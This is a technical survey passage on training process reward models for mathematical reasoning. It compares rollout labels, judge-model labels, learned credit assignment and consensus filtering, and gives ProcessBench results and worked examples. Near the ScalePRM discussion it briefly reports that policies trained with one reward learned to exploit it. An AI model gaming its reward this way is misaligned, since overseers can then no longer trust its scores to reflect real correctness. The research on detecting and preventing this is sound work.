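The model reads the solution once and then scores each candidate answer after each step, so the compute required grows in proportion to the number of steps. The team counts 110 million tokens, about a seventh of OmegaPRM's total. Their compute formula omits the sampling of complete solutions that supplies the candidate answers. This sampling can take considerable compute, but the same solutions serve every step and can also be used as training data. In a test on 100 MATH problems, labels made with 30 sampled answers had a balanced accuracy of 74.2%, compared with 77.9% when the team used all the answers from 512 solutions per problem.

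Royer and colleagues compared their PRMs with models that other teams had trained on other data, so their results don't isolate the effect of replacing rollouts. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (Lee, Hong and Lee, 2026) reports a more controlled test of a similar method, CPMI. CPMI also measures how far a step shifts the model toward the right answer and away from wrong ones, but it averages over four wrong answers instead of using only the most probable one.

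Lee and colleagues labeled the same 80,000 solutions with CPMI and with eight rollouts per step, using the same labeling model. CPMI took 16% as long as the rollouts and generated 2% as many tokens. The PRM trained on CPMI's labels also did better, and the published efficiency ratios imply that its ProcessBench F1 was about a quarter higher. CPMI's scores were noisy at the start of a solution, where the model is still far from any answer. Using rollouts for the first step and CPMI for the rest improved the PRM further and took 30% as long as using rollouts for every step.

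### Learning step scores from final answers

Another approach is to train the PRM without step labels, on whole solutions marked only by whether the final answer is right. One version is the implicit PRM, which derives step scores from a model's token probabilities. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) proposes another, learnable credit assignment (LCA), based on the principle that a solution is wrong if and only if at least one of its steps is wrong.

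After each step t, the PRM outputs pₜ, the probability that the solution contains an error by that point. LCA combines these into one prediction for the whole solution:

P = Σ wₜ pₜ, where wₜ = exp(pₜ/α) ÷ Σⱼ exp(pⱼ/α)

The weights add up to 1 and favor steps with a high error probability. The training loss compares P with the outcome, so the PRM has to infer which steps account for the wrong answers. Its error estimates fall for opening steps that also occur in successful solutions and rise for mistakes that occur mainly in failed ones.

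The smaller the constant α, the more the worst steps dominate P. If the four step scores are 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, P is 0.65 with α = 1 and 0.89 with α = 0.2. As α approaches 0, P approaches the highest score, matching the weakest-link principle exactly. Jia and colleagues tried that first, but the PRM soon turned into an ORM. It gave scores near zero to every step but the last, because the complete solution is enough to predict the outcome. With softer weights, every step keeps some influence on the loss.

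The paper proves that, for a small enough α, the PRM that minimizes the expected loss labels every partial solution correctly. The proof assumes that the outcome labels are consistent with the steps and that correct partial solutions don't occur almost exclusively in failed solutions. The second assumption doesn't hold for very hard problems, where rollout labels also fail.

LCA needs no computation beyond ordinary training. Jia and colleagues trained it on the Math-Shepherd solutions after discarding the step labels, and it beat a PRM trained on those labels. It also beat a PRM trained on data from their run of OmegaPRM. That PRM scored 30.8 on ProcessBench with a 7-billion-parameter base model and 25.3 with a 3-billion-parameter one. Because no official OmegaPRM code was available, they used an outside implementation, and they ran it with an older completer.

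LCA did far better in another experiment, with an F1 of 64.3, close to that of a PRM trained on human step labels. In that experiment, the team used PRM800K and labeled a solution correct only if people had found no error in any step. Flawed solutions with right answers seem to explain little of the lower scores elsewhere, because the F1 fell only to 62.0 when the team replaced 20% of the correct solutions with flawed ones and still labeled them correct. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in the base model and the solutions between the two experiments.

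*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes TIPS, which applies a similar idea to a reward model that writes out its reasoning. The model reasons through a solution, labels each step, and then gives a verdict on the whole. Reinforcement learning rewards only the verdict. Training improves the step labels to the extent that checking the steps helps the model reach the right verdict, but it doesn't directly penalize a wrong label.

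### Training without known answers

All of these methods depend on knowing which final answers are correct. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) also removes this requirement, using a language model's own assessment of each step as the training signal.

The team gives the model a solution with a plus or minus sign after each step and reads the probability of each sign. The score for a possible first error at step j is the sum of the log-probabilities of a plus after every earlier step and a minus after step j. Suppose the probabilities of a plus after four steps are 0.9, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. A first error at step 2 then has probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, which is higher than the probability of no error, 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.054.

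On its own, this is using the model as a judge. Gadetsky and colleagues strengthen the signal by scoring about 13 solutions together in one long text, so the score for each solution also depends on the earlier solutions and their proposed labels. They then use reinforcement learning to train a PRM, built on the same model, to propose error positions with a high joint score. The trained PRM processes one solution at a time.

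Because language models tend to continue a pattern, joint scoring can give a high score to a batch in which every solution is labeled as having its error at step 1, or every one as error-free, whatever the solutions contain. The team added a penalty that applies when these two labels make up more than about 75% of a batch.

Training took about 5.5 hours on eight H200 GPUs, compared with 4.25 hours for a PRM trained on human labels for the same solutions. The PRM beat the scoring model it learned from on all four parts of ProcessBench. On flawed Omni-MATH solutions, for example, it found the first error 34% of the time, compared with 19% for the scoring model when it judged each solution separately. But training doesn't use known answers, so the PRM will probably also miss mistakes that the scoring model consistently marks as correct.

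### ProcessBench results

The table compares each method with the closest baseline from the same study. The figures are F1 scores on all of ProcessBench. For the unsupervised PRM and its baseline, they are averages of the benchmark's four parts.

| Method | Base model of the PRM | F1 | Baseline in the same study | Baseline F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCNIG | Ministral 3 8B | 73.2 | Same method with only the reference answer | 70.1 |
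| MCNIG | Ministral 3 14B | 75.1 | none | – |
| LCA | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 40.2 | Rollout labels on the same solutions | 27.8 |
| LCA | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 37.6 | Rollout labels on the same solutions | 21.8 |
| Unsupervised PRM | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 48.4 | The same model as judge | 37.2 |

The comparisons within a row are more reliable than those between rows. The MCNIG models were trained on 1.49 million solutions to problems in mathematics, programming and medicine, while LCA used about 445,000 solutions by older models. Scores for existing models also vary between papers. Royer and colleagues report an F1 of 41.1 for Math-Shepherd's PRM, while Jia and colleagues report 31.5. Jia and colleagues also chose α based on scores on the MATH part of ProcessBench, which may slightly inflate LCA's results, although they tuned several competing methods on the same part.

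In the studies that compared them directly, PRMs trained on labels that took less compute to produce were better than PRMs trained on rollout labels. This suggests that rollout labels contain errors.

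## Why rollout labels misjudge steps

A rollout label measures how often a completer reaches the known answer from a given step, but a PRM is meant to predict whether the step is correct. The two usually agree, because a mistake tends to lower the chance of success. When they disagree, the label can be a false positive, which marks a flawed step as correct, or a false negative, which marks a sound step as incorrect.

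### Value and correctness

The soft label estimates value, the completer's chance of success, which depends on the problem, the text so far and the completer. A step's correctness depends only on the problem and the text. A step that converts 212 in base 3 to 23 in base 10 is correct no matter which model continues the solution. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* gives this dependence on the completer as its main objection to rollout labels.

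If the value is v, the probability that N independent rollouts produce a hard label of 1 is

P(hard label = 1) = 1 − (1 − v)^N

The formula has no term for correctness. A mistake affects the label only to the extent that it lowers v.

*Reasoning Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers often use "reward model" and "value model" interchangeably. It uses the first term for a model that scores the step just taken and the second for one that predicts long-term success. Zhang and colleagues make a similar distinction and conclude that training a PRM on rollout labels effectively builds a value model into it.

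A step's value is still worth knowing, because a correct step may not help solve the problem. In *DuaShepherd*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained two PRMs from the same 7-billion-parameter model, one on PRM800K's human labels and one on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels. On ProcessBench, the PRM trained on human labels had an average F1 of 57.5, and the one trained on rollout labels had 25.3. Their scores were close on GSM8K (61.2 and 60.3) but far apart on Omni-MATH (51.0 and 4.1).

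The two PRMs were much closer at choosing among 64 solutions to MATH problems. The PRM trained on rollout labels matched the PRM trained on human labels when one policy wrote the solutions, scored 5 percentage points lower with a second policy, and scored 1.2 points higher with a third. Multiplying the two models' scores gave a ProcessBench F1 of 63.0, higher than either model reached alone. Rollout labels therefore seem to contain useful information that the human labels lack, although the two training sets also contain different solutions.

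Mistakes usually reduce the chance of success, so it is too strong to call the two signals orthogonal, as Wu and colleagues do. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) also describes them as potentially orthogonal. The gain from combining them shows only that neither can replace the other.

### A repaired mistake and an unfinished problem

One problem asks for the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101. A language model correctly found that 10101 = 3 × 7 × 481, but then treated 481 as prime and answered 3 + 481 = 484. The correct answer is 3 + 37 = 40, because 481 = 13 × 37. Suppose a completer generates eight rollouts from the step with the false claim that 481 is prime. If just one rollout divides 481 by 13 and reaches 40, that step gets a hard label of 1.

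The example comes from *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, where a PRM trained on rollout labels scored this step 88.9 out of 100. This score is the model's output rather than a label, but one would expect such a high score if the training data contained many repaired mistakes.

A case from Ding and colleagues illustrates the opposite error. The problem asks for all positive integers a, b and c such that a³ + b³ + c³ = (abc)², and the only solution is 1, 2 and 3, in any order. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, an open mathematics model, solved it in one of eight attempts. The successful attempt starts by ruling out a = b = c, because 3a³ = a⁶ would require a³ = 3, which no integer satisfies.

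A correct early step leaves most of the work to the completer. If the completer's chance of success from there is still about one in eight, there is about a 34% chance that all eight rollouts will fail. The step would then be labeled 0, marking an error near the beginning of a correct solution.

### What more rollouts can and cannot fix

The table applies the formula to two steps. The first is correct, but the problem is so hard that each rollout reaches the right answer with probability 0.1. The second contains a mistake, which each rollout corrects with probability 0.1.

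| Rollouts per step | Chance that the sound step is labeled wrong | Chance that the flawed step is labeled correct |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 34% |
| 8 | 43% | 57% |
| 16 | 19% | 81% |
| 32 | 3% | 97% |

More rollouts reduce false negatives and increase false positives. Each row adds up to 100% because both steps have the same value and therefore the same distribution of labels. Soft labels don't help here, because with enough rollouts both steps would get a soft label very close to 0.1. That is an accurate estimate of their value, but it doesn't show which step is wrong.

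False negatives also accumulate over a solution. If five sound steps each have a value of 0.1, the chance that all five pass with eight rollouts each is about 6%, assuming independent results, so a labeler that checks the steps in order would nearly always stop too soon.

On easier problems, a small number of rollouts can work better. Suppose a rollout reaches the correct answer 50% of the time from a sound step and 5% of the time from a flawed one, and a step passes if any rollout succeeds. With four rollouts, the sound step fails 6% of the time and the flawed one passes 19% of the time. With eight, these rates are 0.4% and 34%. This may be why Math-Shepherd's hard labels agreed best with human labels at four rollouts per step on grade-school problems.

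Raising the threshold for a hard label also trades false positives for false negatives. Zhang and colleagues tested thresholds from 1/8 to 7/8 on their 3 million solutions. The PRMs got worse at both best-of-8 selection and ProcessBench as the threshold rose, and accepting a step after a single success worked best. In their data, the added false negatives apparently did more harm than the avoided false positives would have.

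EpicPRM adjusts for the difficulty of the problem but still measures value. Sun and colleagues checked it on 1,000 human-labeled steps from PRM800K and found that some steps labeled wrong still led to successful rollouts. They also suggest that some correct steps lower the success rate because their reasoning is unconventional and harder for the completer to continue.

### Wrong steps that lead to right answers

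A flawed step can also pass when the solution reaches the right answer without correcting the error. In one ProcessBench problem, the task is to find the least possible sum of distinct positive integers whose product is 84. In its third step, a model chose 7, 2, 2 and 3, even though the numbers must be distinct. It added them and got 14, which is also the sum of the correct set, 3, 4 and 7.

A completer that continues from the third step only has to add four numbers to reach the known answer. All eight rollouts would probably succeed, so the soft label would be close to 1, and running more rollouts would give a similar result. Checking for rollouts that go back and fix the step wouldn't help either, because there would be none.

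A PRM trained on many solutions can still detect such a mistake. Jia and colleagues trained their PRM only on whether final answers were right, yet its estimated probability of an error rose from 0.03 after the second step to 0.84 after the third. Presumably, repeating a number where the problem forbids it leads to wrong answers in other solutions often enough for the PRM to learn to flag it.

These cases become more common as problems get harder. In ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues found that they rose to more than half of right-answer solutions on Omni-MATH. The rise appeared in every model's solutions, and no model stood out as especially prone to such errors. Zhang and colleagues, also on Alibaba's Qwen team, saw a similar rise when they hand-checked right-answer solutions from a single model.

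The solutions in these studies came from open models from 2024, so the exact shares may not apply to current models. The pattern still hurts automatic labeling, because rollouts are least informative on the problems where step labels would add the most beyond checking the final answer.

PRMs trained on rollout labels also miss wrong steps in solutions that reach the right answer. Zhang and colleagues tested several PRMs on the 521 ProcessBench solutions of this kind. A PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels located the error 3.8% of the time on average, while one trained from the same base model on PRM800K located it 38.2% of the time.

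Rollout labels may also misjudge some kinds of mistakes more often than others. Ding and colleagues found that their PRM, trained on partly cleaned rollout labels, caught 15 of 20 calculation errors but only 9 of 20 logical errors and 10 of 20 conceptual ones. A wrong number usually changes the final answer, whereas an unjustified inference often doesn't. With so few cases, though, the difference could partly be chance.

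### How often the labels are wrong

Ding and colleagues found error rates of over 50%, which include both labels that place the error too early and labels that place it too late. To separate the two, they compared the step at which rollouts first failed with the step that ProcessBench's experts had marked. They used four completers with eight rollouts per step. Each completer also attempted every problem 16 times from scratch, and they called its success rate on these attempts "self-confidence".

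Labels that placed the error too early were concentrated on problems that the completer rarely solved. This is the false negative pattern, in which the completer fails even from correct steps. The distribution of labels that placed the error too late depended more on the model. They were concentrated on problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct usually solved, where it could also repair mistakes, but were spread more evenly with the weaker Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

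Labels were still better overall when success rates were high. On problems a completer usually solved, a smaller share of its labels was wrong, and solutions it marked as error-free were less likely to contain an error. When it did misplace an error on these problems, it usually put it slightly too late, which is less damaging than putting it at a random position. Ding and colleagues use these patterns to decide which labels to trust.

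*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* compared hard labels with human labels for individual steps in part of PRM800K, using seven Qwen2.5 models as completers. F1 in this table is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, not the ProcessBench F1.

| Completer | Accuracy (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 65.5 | 69.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 66.5 | 65.0 |
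| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 64.6 | 67.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 66.5 | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 61.0 | 52.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 61.0 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 63.1 | 54.9 |

Model size made little difference. The smallest model had the highest F1, and the three general-purpose models had the lowest despite being at least as large as the mathematics models. In the study, the labels also deviated significantly from human judgment at every number of rollouts tested. This fits the calculation above, in which extra rollouts reduce one kind of error but increase the other.

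These accuracies are well below the 78% to 86% that the Math-Shepherd and Athena teams reported, and the mix of correct and flawed steps may explain much of the gap. The study's published scores are consistent only if F1 measures detection of flawed steps and roughly 45% to 59% of the tested steps are flawed. Giving every step the more common label would then be right 50% to 59% of the time, so the 61% to 63% from the general-purpose completers is a small improvement. The same calculation suggests that labels from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct marked fewer than half of the flawed steps as wrong, while those from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B marked at least two thirds.

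Comparing two completers can also reveal label errors, without any human labels. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) used a Qwen-based and a Llama-based completer to label the same 1,000 solutions. Their hard labels matched on only 79% of steps. One of the two labels must be wrong on the remaining 21%, and both may be wrong on some of the steps where they agree. Agreement fell as solutions got longer. Because labels depend on the completer, they can also go out of date as a policy changes during training.

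### Completers that correct themselves

Both completers in that experiment wrote long solutions in which they checked and revised their own work. OpenAI's o1 made this style prominent in 2024, and many later models use it. It helps models solve problems but makes false positive labels more common. If a completer repairs a mistake half the time, at least one of eight rollouts will succeed 99.6% of the time. That is why nearly every step passed with the Athena team's self-checking completer.

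*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* helps estimate how much these repairs matter. It used a judge model to identify successful rollouts that had reached the answer by explicitly correcting the step under test, and counted them as failures. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, label accuracy rose by 3.6 to 7.2 percentage points for the three general-purpose completers and by 1.4 to 2.8 points for the four mathematics models.

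Repairs therefore account for some of the errors, and for more of them with the general-purpose models. Accuracy was still below 70%, so either the judge missed many repairs or much of the noise has other causes, such as failed rollouts from sound steps and mistakes that don't change the answer.

Models appear to correct themselves less often than their writing suggests. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that reasoning models' reflections, the text they write after their first candidate answer, mostly confirm that answer instead of changing it. Training on solutions with many reflections improved accuracy mainly by making the first answer more likely to be right.

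This finding doesn't rule out frequent repairs during labeling. The study looked at reflection after a model had reached its own answer, while a completer may notice an error halfway through a solution it was given. The hard label also requires only one successful repair in eight attempts, so a model that usually confirms its mistakes can still produce many false positive labels.

Harder problems give models more room for revision. Yang and colleagues counted words such as "rethink" and "reconsider" in their Qwen-based model's solutions and found an average of 2.5 per solution on GSM8K and 12.0 on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The average number of steps rose from 6.9 to 25.8. Longer solutions therefore have more steps to label and give the model more chances to correct an earlier error.

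### What happens to the first error

Self-correction also causes problems when it appears in the solution being labeled. Researchers usually look for the first error because everything after it depends on a mistake. Jia and colleagues formalize this by labeling the whole solution up to a given step instead of the step alone. Once that text contains an error, every longer version does too, so the labels can change only once, from correct to incorrect, at the first error.

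Suppose the solution to the factoring problem continues: "481 is prime. Wait, 481 = 13 × 37, so the largest prime factor is 37." The first sentence is wrong, but the second corrects it and the final answer is right. The usual rule labels the whole solution after the first sentence incorrect. That label describes the text accurately, but it gives a PRM no way to tell the correction from another mistake.

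Backtracking also undermines binary search, which assumes that if rollouts fail from one step, they will fail from every later step. If rollouts fail from the false statement but succeed after the correction, the search can miss the error.

Yang and colleagues use two rules to label the steps after a mistake, instead of relying on a single first error. Under "error propagation", a step is incorrect if it builds on the mistake without correcting it or trying a new approach. Under "error cessation", a step is correct if it fixes the mistake or starts a new, error-free approach. In the factoring example, a step that adds 3 and 481 would be incorrect, and a step that factors 481 would be correct. Labels can therefore change each time the reasoning goes wrong or recovers.

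To test whether the change was worthwhile, the team trained two PRMs on the same solutions, one with all the labels and the other with only those up to the first error. With 64 candidate solutions per problem, the PRM trained on all the labels chose a right answer for 79.2% of 500 MATH problems, compared with 78.0% for the other. On AIME 2024, they scored 23.3% and 20.0%, a difference of one problem out of 30. The gap on MATH closed when the team gave the second PRM more solutions, so that both had the same number of labels. The main benefit of labeling steps after the first error on MATH therefore seems to be that each solution supplies more labels.

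The team also tested existing PRMs on solutions with correct answers. Some solutions contained no errors, and others contained mistakes that the model later corrected. Math-Shepherd's PRM accepted 79% of the error-free solutions and 27% of the corrected ones. The rates were 93% and 59% for Skywork-PRM-7B, another open model, and 98% and 88% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Yang and colleagues interpret the drop as a failure to handle reflection. Part of it may come from a difference in standards, because a PRM that looks for the first error should reject a solution that contains one, even if a later step corrects it.

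Jia and colleagues propose keeping the original definition but changing the text it applies to. They represent the reasoning as a graph that links each statement to the statements it follows from. When the model withdraws a claim, they remove the claim and its links from the graph, so the PRM judges only the argument that remains. The estimated probability of an error would rise when the claim that 481 is prime enters the graph and fall when the model withdraws it, so the correction would get credit.

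They haven't tested this idea, which requires identifying the statements each revision withdraws. Yang and colleagues' rules similarly require a person or another model to read the reasoning and decide whether a step repairs an earlier mistake. Counting the rollouts that reach the right answer can't determine this.

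## Asking a judge model to find the first error

In judge labeling, researchers give a language model the problem and the written solution and ask it to find the first wrong step. By reading the step that chooses 7, 2, 2 and 3 as "distinct" integers, the model can detect the repeated 2, a mistake that rollouts could not expose.

### What the judge sees and returns

Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, as their judge. Their prompt contains the problem and the solution, split into numbered paragraphs, but not the known answer. The judge then works through the solution:

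1. It analyzes each paragraph in order, recalculating where necessary.
2. If it finds an error, it explains the error, suggests a correction, skips the remaining paragraphs and concludes "Incorrect".
3. If it reaches the end without finding one, it concludes "Correct".

If the judge's verdict is "Incorrect", the last paragraph it analyzed contains the first error. That step gets the label 0, the steps before it get 1, and the steps after it get no label. If the verdict is "Correct", every step gets 1. In the flawed baker solution, a competent judge would recalculate 60 − 45, get 15 instead of 25, and stop at step 2. The hard rollout labels place the first error at step 3 instead.

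### Rollout, judge and human labels compared

Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs from the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from all three sources. The table gives F1 on each part of ProcessBench, average F1, and average accuracy in best-of-8 selection on seven test sets.

| Source of labels | Solutions | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 | Best-of-8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
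| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Rollouts (team's own data) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Judge (team's own data) | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

The PRM trained on the team's rollout labels did best on grade-school problems, where completers usually succeed from a sound step. On the two hardest sets, the PRM trained on the judge's labels had about twice the F1 of the rollout-trained one, but it was lenient. On Omni-MATH, it passed 95.4% of the sound solutions and found the first error in only 22.3% of the flawed ones.

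In best-of-8 selection, the order of the three main PRMs is reversed. Only one percentage point separates the best from the worst, and all three did worse than majority voting, which scored 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. Rejecting those solutions doesn't improve a PRM's result in this test. The scoring method probably didn't cause the reversal, because the team multiplied the step scores, which suits PRMs trained on human or judge labels. PRMs trained on rollout labels did better when the team used only the last step's score.

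Only the second and third rows use the same solutions. PRM800K leads on ProcessBench despite being the smallest set and covering only MATH problems. Its solutions came from a different policy, and OpenAI deliberately selected convincing wrong answers, which may account for part of that lead. Even the comparison between rollouts and the judge involves different models, because mathematics models wrote the rollouts and a general-purpose model did the judging.

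### Where judges go wrong

The judge scored 61.2 on ProcessBench, falling from 76.2 on GSM8K to 52.2 on Omni-MATH. Judges, like completers, do worst on the hardest problems. On Omni-MATH, the judge passed 90.9% of the sound solutions but found the first error in only 36.6% of the flawed ones. Its labels therefore contain many false positives, and the PRM trained on them also missed many errors.

Other judges make different mistakes. Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a mathematics model of the same size, found only 19.0% of the first errors on Omni-MATH. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, found 55.7% but passed 68.0% of the sound solutions, so its labels would include many more false negatives. OpenAI's o1-mini, also from 2024, reached an average F1 of 87.9, far above any PRM in the table. A judge's ability limits the quality of its labels, so this limit rises as models improve.

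Judges can also be hard to use. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models as judges on the two hardest parts of ProcessBench. Changing a few words of the prompt could move F1 by 3 to 4 points. Many replies contained no usable verdict, because the model tried to solve the problem instead of judging the solution, or repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. One 14-billion-parameter judge's accurate replies were mostly under 3,000 tokens, while many of its inaccurate ones ran to 7,000 or 8,000.

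### Adding a reference solution or a calculator

*SPARE* (Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych, 2025) gives the judge a worked reference solution. In a single reply, the judge goes through every step of the solution being checked, names the matching reference steps, explains whether the step is right and labels it +1 or −1. If a solution to the baker problem computes 5 × 12 − 45 = 15 in one line, the judge has to compare that line with both the multiplication and the subtraction in the reference. About a fifth of the steps in a hand-labeled sample needed a comparison with several reference steps. The older entailment method could match a step to only one.

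With Llama 3 8B as the judge, its labels agreed with human labels on 76.2% of steps from MATH, compared with 76.4% for rollout labels. The judge used an average of 4,591 tokens, less than half the 10,569 that rollouts used. It seldom rejected a sound step, and did so less often than rollouts, but it missed more of the flawed steps, most of which rollouts caught.

The PRMs that Rizvi and colleagues trained on these labels were very lenient. The one built on Llama 3 8B passed 91.6% of the sound MATH solutions in ProcessBench but found the first error in only 6.1% of the flawed ones. A version built on Qwen2.5-3B found it in 16.0%. Both were trained on only 40,500 examples, but the results suggest that a reference solution doesn't make up for a weak judge. The method also needs a full written solution to each problem.

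Software can check calculations more reliably than a judge can. *GroundedPRM* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) checks each step by turning it into a query for a tool such as Wolfram Alpha. It combines this verdict with the final answers that a tree search reaches. In one of the paper's examples, a model adds nine quiz scores and gets 570 instead of 630, apparently because it left out the last score, 60. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, accepted the step, but the tool caught the error.

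The *GroundedPRM* model was trained on 40,000 examples and scored 39.7 on ProcessBench. Math-Shepherd's PRM scored 31.5 with about ten times as many examples. Labels aren't the only difference between the two models, because GroundedPRM also writes an explanation of each verdict. Its score is still well below the 56.5 that Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team got with human labels.

A tool can check only the query it receives. In the face-mask solution, a calculator would confirm that 6 × 2 = 12 but could not check the phrase "2 days in a day". *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (2026) gives a similar example from physics, in which a step satisfies every symbolic check but uses momentum where the problem calls for kinetic energy. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) takes its training data from logic and theorem proving, where software can check the reasoning as well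 as the arithmetic. A PRM trained this way must then apply what it learned to solutions in ordinary language.

### PRMs that write out a check

The PRMs in the Qwen comparison output a score directly after reading a step. A generative PRM first checks the step in writing, as a judge does, and then gives a verdict such as "yes" or "no". The step's score is the probability the model assigns to "yes". Users can also sample several checks of the same step and average the scores.

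Such a PRM needs written checks as training data. Three projects from 2025 used a larger model to write these checks, then discarded any whose verdicts disagreed with step labels from another source.

| PRM | Model that wrote the checks | Labels used to filter them | Training examples kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkPRM | QwQ-32B-Preview | Human (PRM800K) | 1,000 solutions |
| R-PRM | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Human (PRM800K) | About 289,000 single steps |
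| GenPRM | QwQ-32B | Rollouts | 23,000 solutions |

*Process Reward Models That Think* introduces ThinkPRM, which was trained on 1,000 solutions with about 8,000 human step labels. On ProcessBench, it scored up to 8 points higher than a PRM that scores steps directly, which was built on the same base model and trained on all 712,000 labels in PRM800K. The label count understates ThinkPRM's training data, however, because it also learned from written checks generated by a strong reasoning model.

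How the checks are filtered matters a great deal. Khalifa and colleagues trained one PRM on 65,000 checks that matched the human labels at every step. They trained another on 128,000 checks, keeping any check whose last verdict agreed with whether the final answer was right. The first PRM was clearly better at guiding a search for solutions, despite having about half the data.

*R-PRM* provides a closer comparison with direct scoring, because its PRM shares a base model and a source of labels with the human-label PRM in the Qwen comparison. The generative PRM scored 65.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for the direct scorer, but it sampled ten checks per step and so used far more compute at test time. A second round of training taught it to prefer checks that reach the human verdict, which raised its score to 70.4. This also made the PRM stricter. On Omni-MATH, the share of first errors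 it found rose from 40.1% to 55.5%, but the share of sound solutions it passed fell from 75.5% to 65.6%.

Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scores only 58.0 as a judge, so the 7-billion-parameter PRM surpassed the model that wrote its training checks. A judge's ability therefore needn't limit the PRM if a better source of labels removes the judge's mistakes, but this requires human step labels. Rizvi and colleagues object that automatic labeling is supposed to supply such labels, and that other subjects may not have any.

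In *GenPRM*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) avoid human labels by comparing the written checks with rollout labels, which still requires known answers. They discarded the data where the two disagreed, about 51% of the total. Their checks also include short programs that test the step, and the PRM receives each program's output before giving its verdict. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 75.2 with one check per step and 80.5 with eight. A PRM trained on the same data to give its verdict directly scored 60.0.

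Most of the gain came from the written reasoning. A version trained without programs still scored 78.8 with eight checks per step. The programs may be more useful for long calculations, but they have the same limits as other tools.

### Voting over many checks, without known answers

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, use neither human labels nor known answers. They spend more compute on judging instead:

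1. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct writes eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems.
2. A judge, Qwen3-32B, checks each solution 16 times independently and marks every step correct or incorrect.
3. A majority vote over the 16 checks sets the label for each step.
4. A program picks at random one check that agrees with the vote on every step, and this becomes the training example.

A 14-billion-parameter PRM trained on these labels scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 63.9 when the judge checked each solution only once. Voting only on whether the whole solution was correct gave a score of 66.6, which rose to 66.9 when the judge also criticized and revised the selected check.

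The team also labeled 788 steps by hand without seeing the automatic labels. The majority vote matched the hand labels on 89% of the steps, and a single check matched them on 76%. Voting also helped when a weaker judge, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, checked the solutions it had written. The PRM's score rose from 61.8 with one check to 65.1 with the vote, which was higher than its score with a single check by the 32-billion-parameter judge.

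Showing the larger judge the known answer gave a score of 66.4, slightly below the vote. Rahman and colleagues argue that the answer biases the judge, making it approve flawed steps in solutions that end correctly and reject sound steps in those that don't. That may happen, but the answer still raised the score by 2.5 points over a single check without it. The comparison with the vote also appears to be between 16 checks without the answer and one check with it. Sixteen checks with the answer might score higher than either.

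Unlike in the GenPRM experiments, the PRM scored lower, at 65.7, when it had to explain its verdicts. But the version with explanations was the better reward for reinforcement learning. A policy trained with it averaged 47.4% on six sets of mathematics problems, compared with 43.9% for one trained on known answers. However, policies learned to exploit some forms of the reward.

Voting corrects most of the mistakes that a judge makes less than half the time. If the judge misjudges a step in 30% of its checks, the majority of 16 independent checks, with ties broken at random, will be wrong about 5% of the time. At a 70% error rate, the majority will be wrong about 95% of the time. More checks therefore make a systematic mistake more likely to end up in the labels, and the agreement among the checks makes the wrong label look more certain.

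## Filtering the labels and training the reward model

Comparing a judge's verdict with a different kind of evidence can expose some of the systematic mistakes that repeating the judge's check can't remove. Rollouts provide such evidence because they depend on the known answer, which the judge isn't given. Zhang and colleagues use this comparison in consensus filtering, which keeps a solution for training only if the rollouts and the judge give the same location for the first error.

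### Consensus filtering

The filter works on whole solutions:

1. A completer writes eight rollouts from each step, and a program turns the results into hard labels. The first step labeled 0 is where the rollouts place the first error.
2. A judge model reads the same solution and names the first wrong step, or reports that there is none.
3. A program compares the two results. It keeps the solution if both name the same step or both find no error, and otherwise discards the whole solution.

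In an example from Ding and colleagues, a model had to work out how long Carla needs to download a 200 GB file at 2 GB per minute. After 40% of the download, her computer restarts, which takes 20 minutes, and she has to start over. The model overlooked that she has to start over, and its third step counted only the remaining 120 GB. Suppose all eight rollouts from this step build on the 120 GB and miss the correct answer, 160 minutes, and the judge notices the mistake. The table compares this case with two solutions from earlier sections, assuming a competent judge.

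| Solution | First error according to rollouts | First error according to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla's download | Step 3 | Step 3 | Kept |
| The baker's bags (60 − 45 = 25) | Step 3 | Step 2 | Discarded |
| "Distinct" integers 7, 2, 2 and 3 | None | Step 3 | Discarded |

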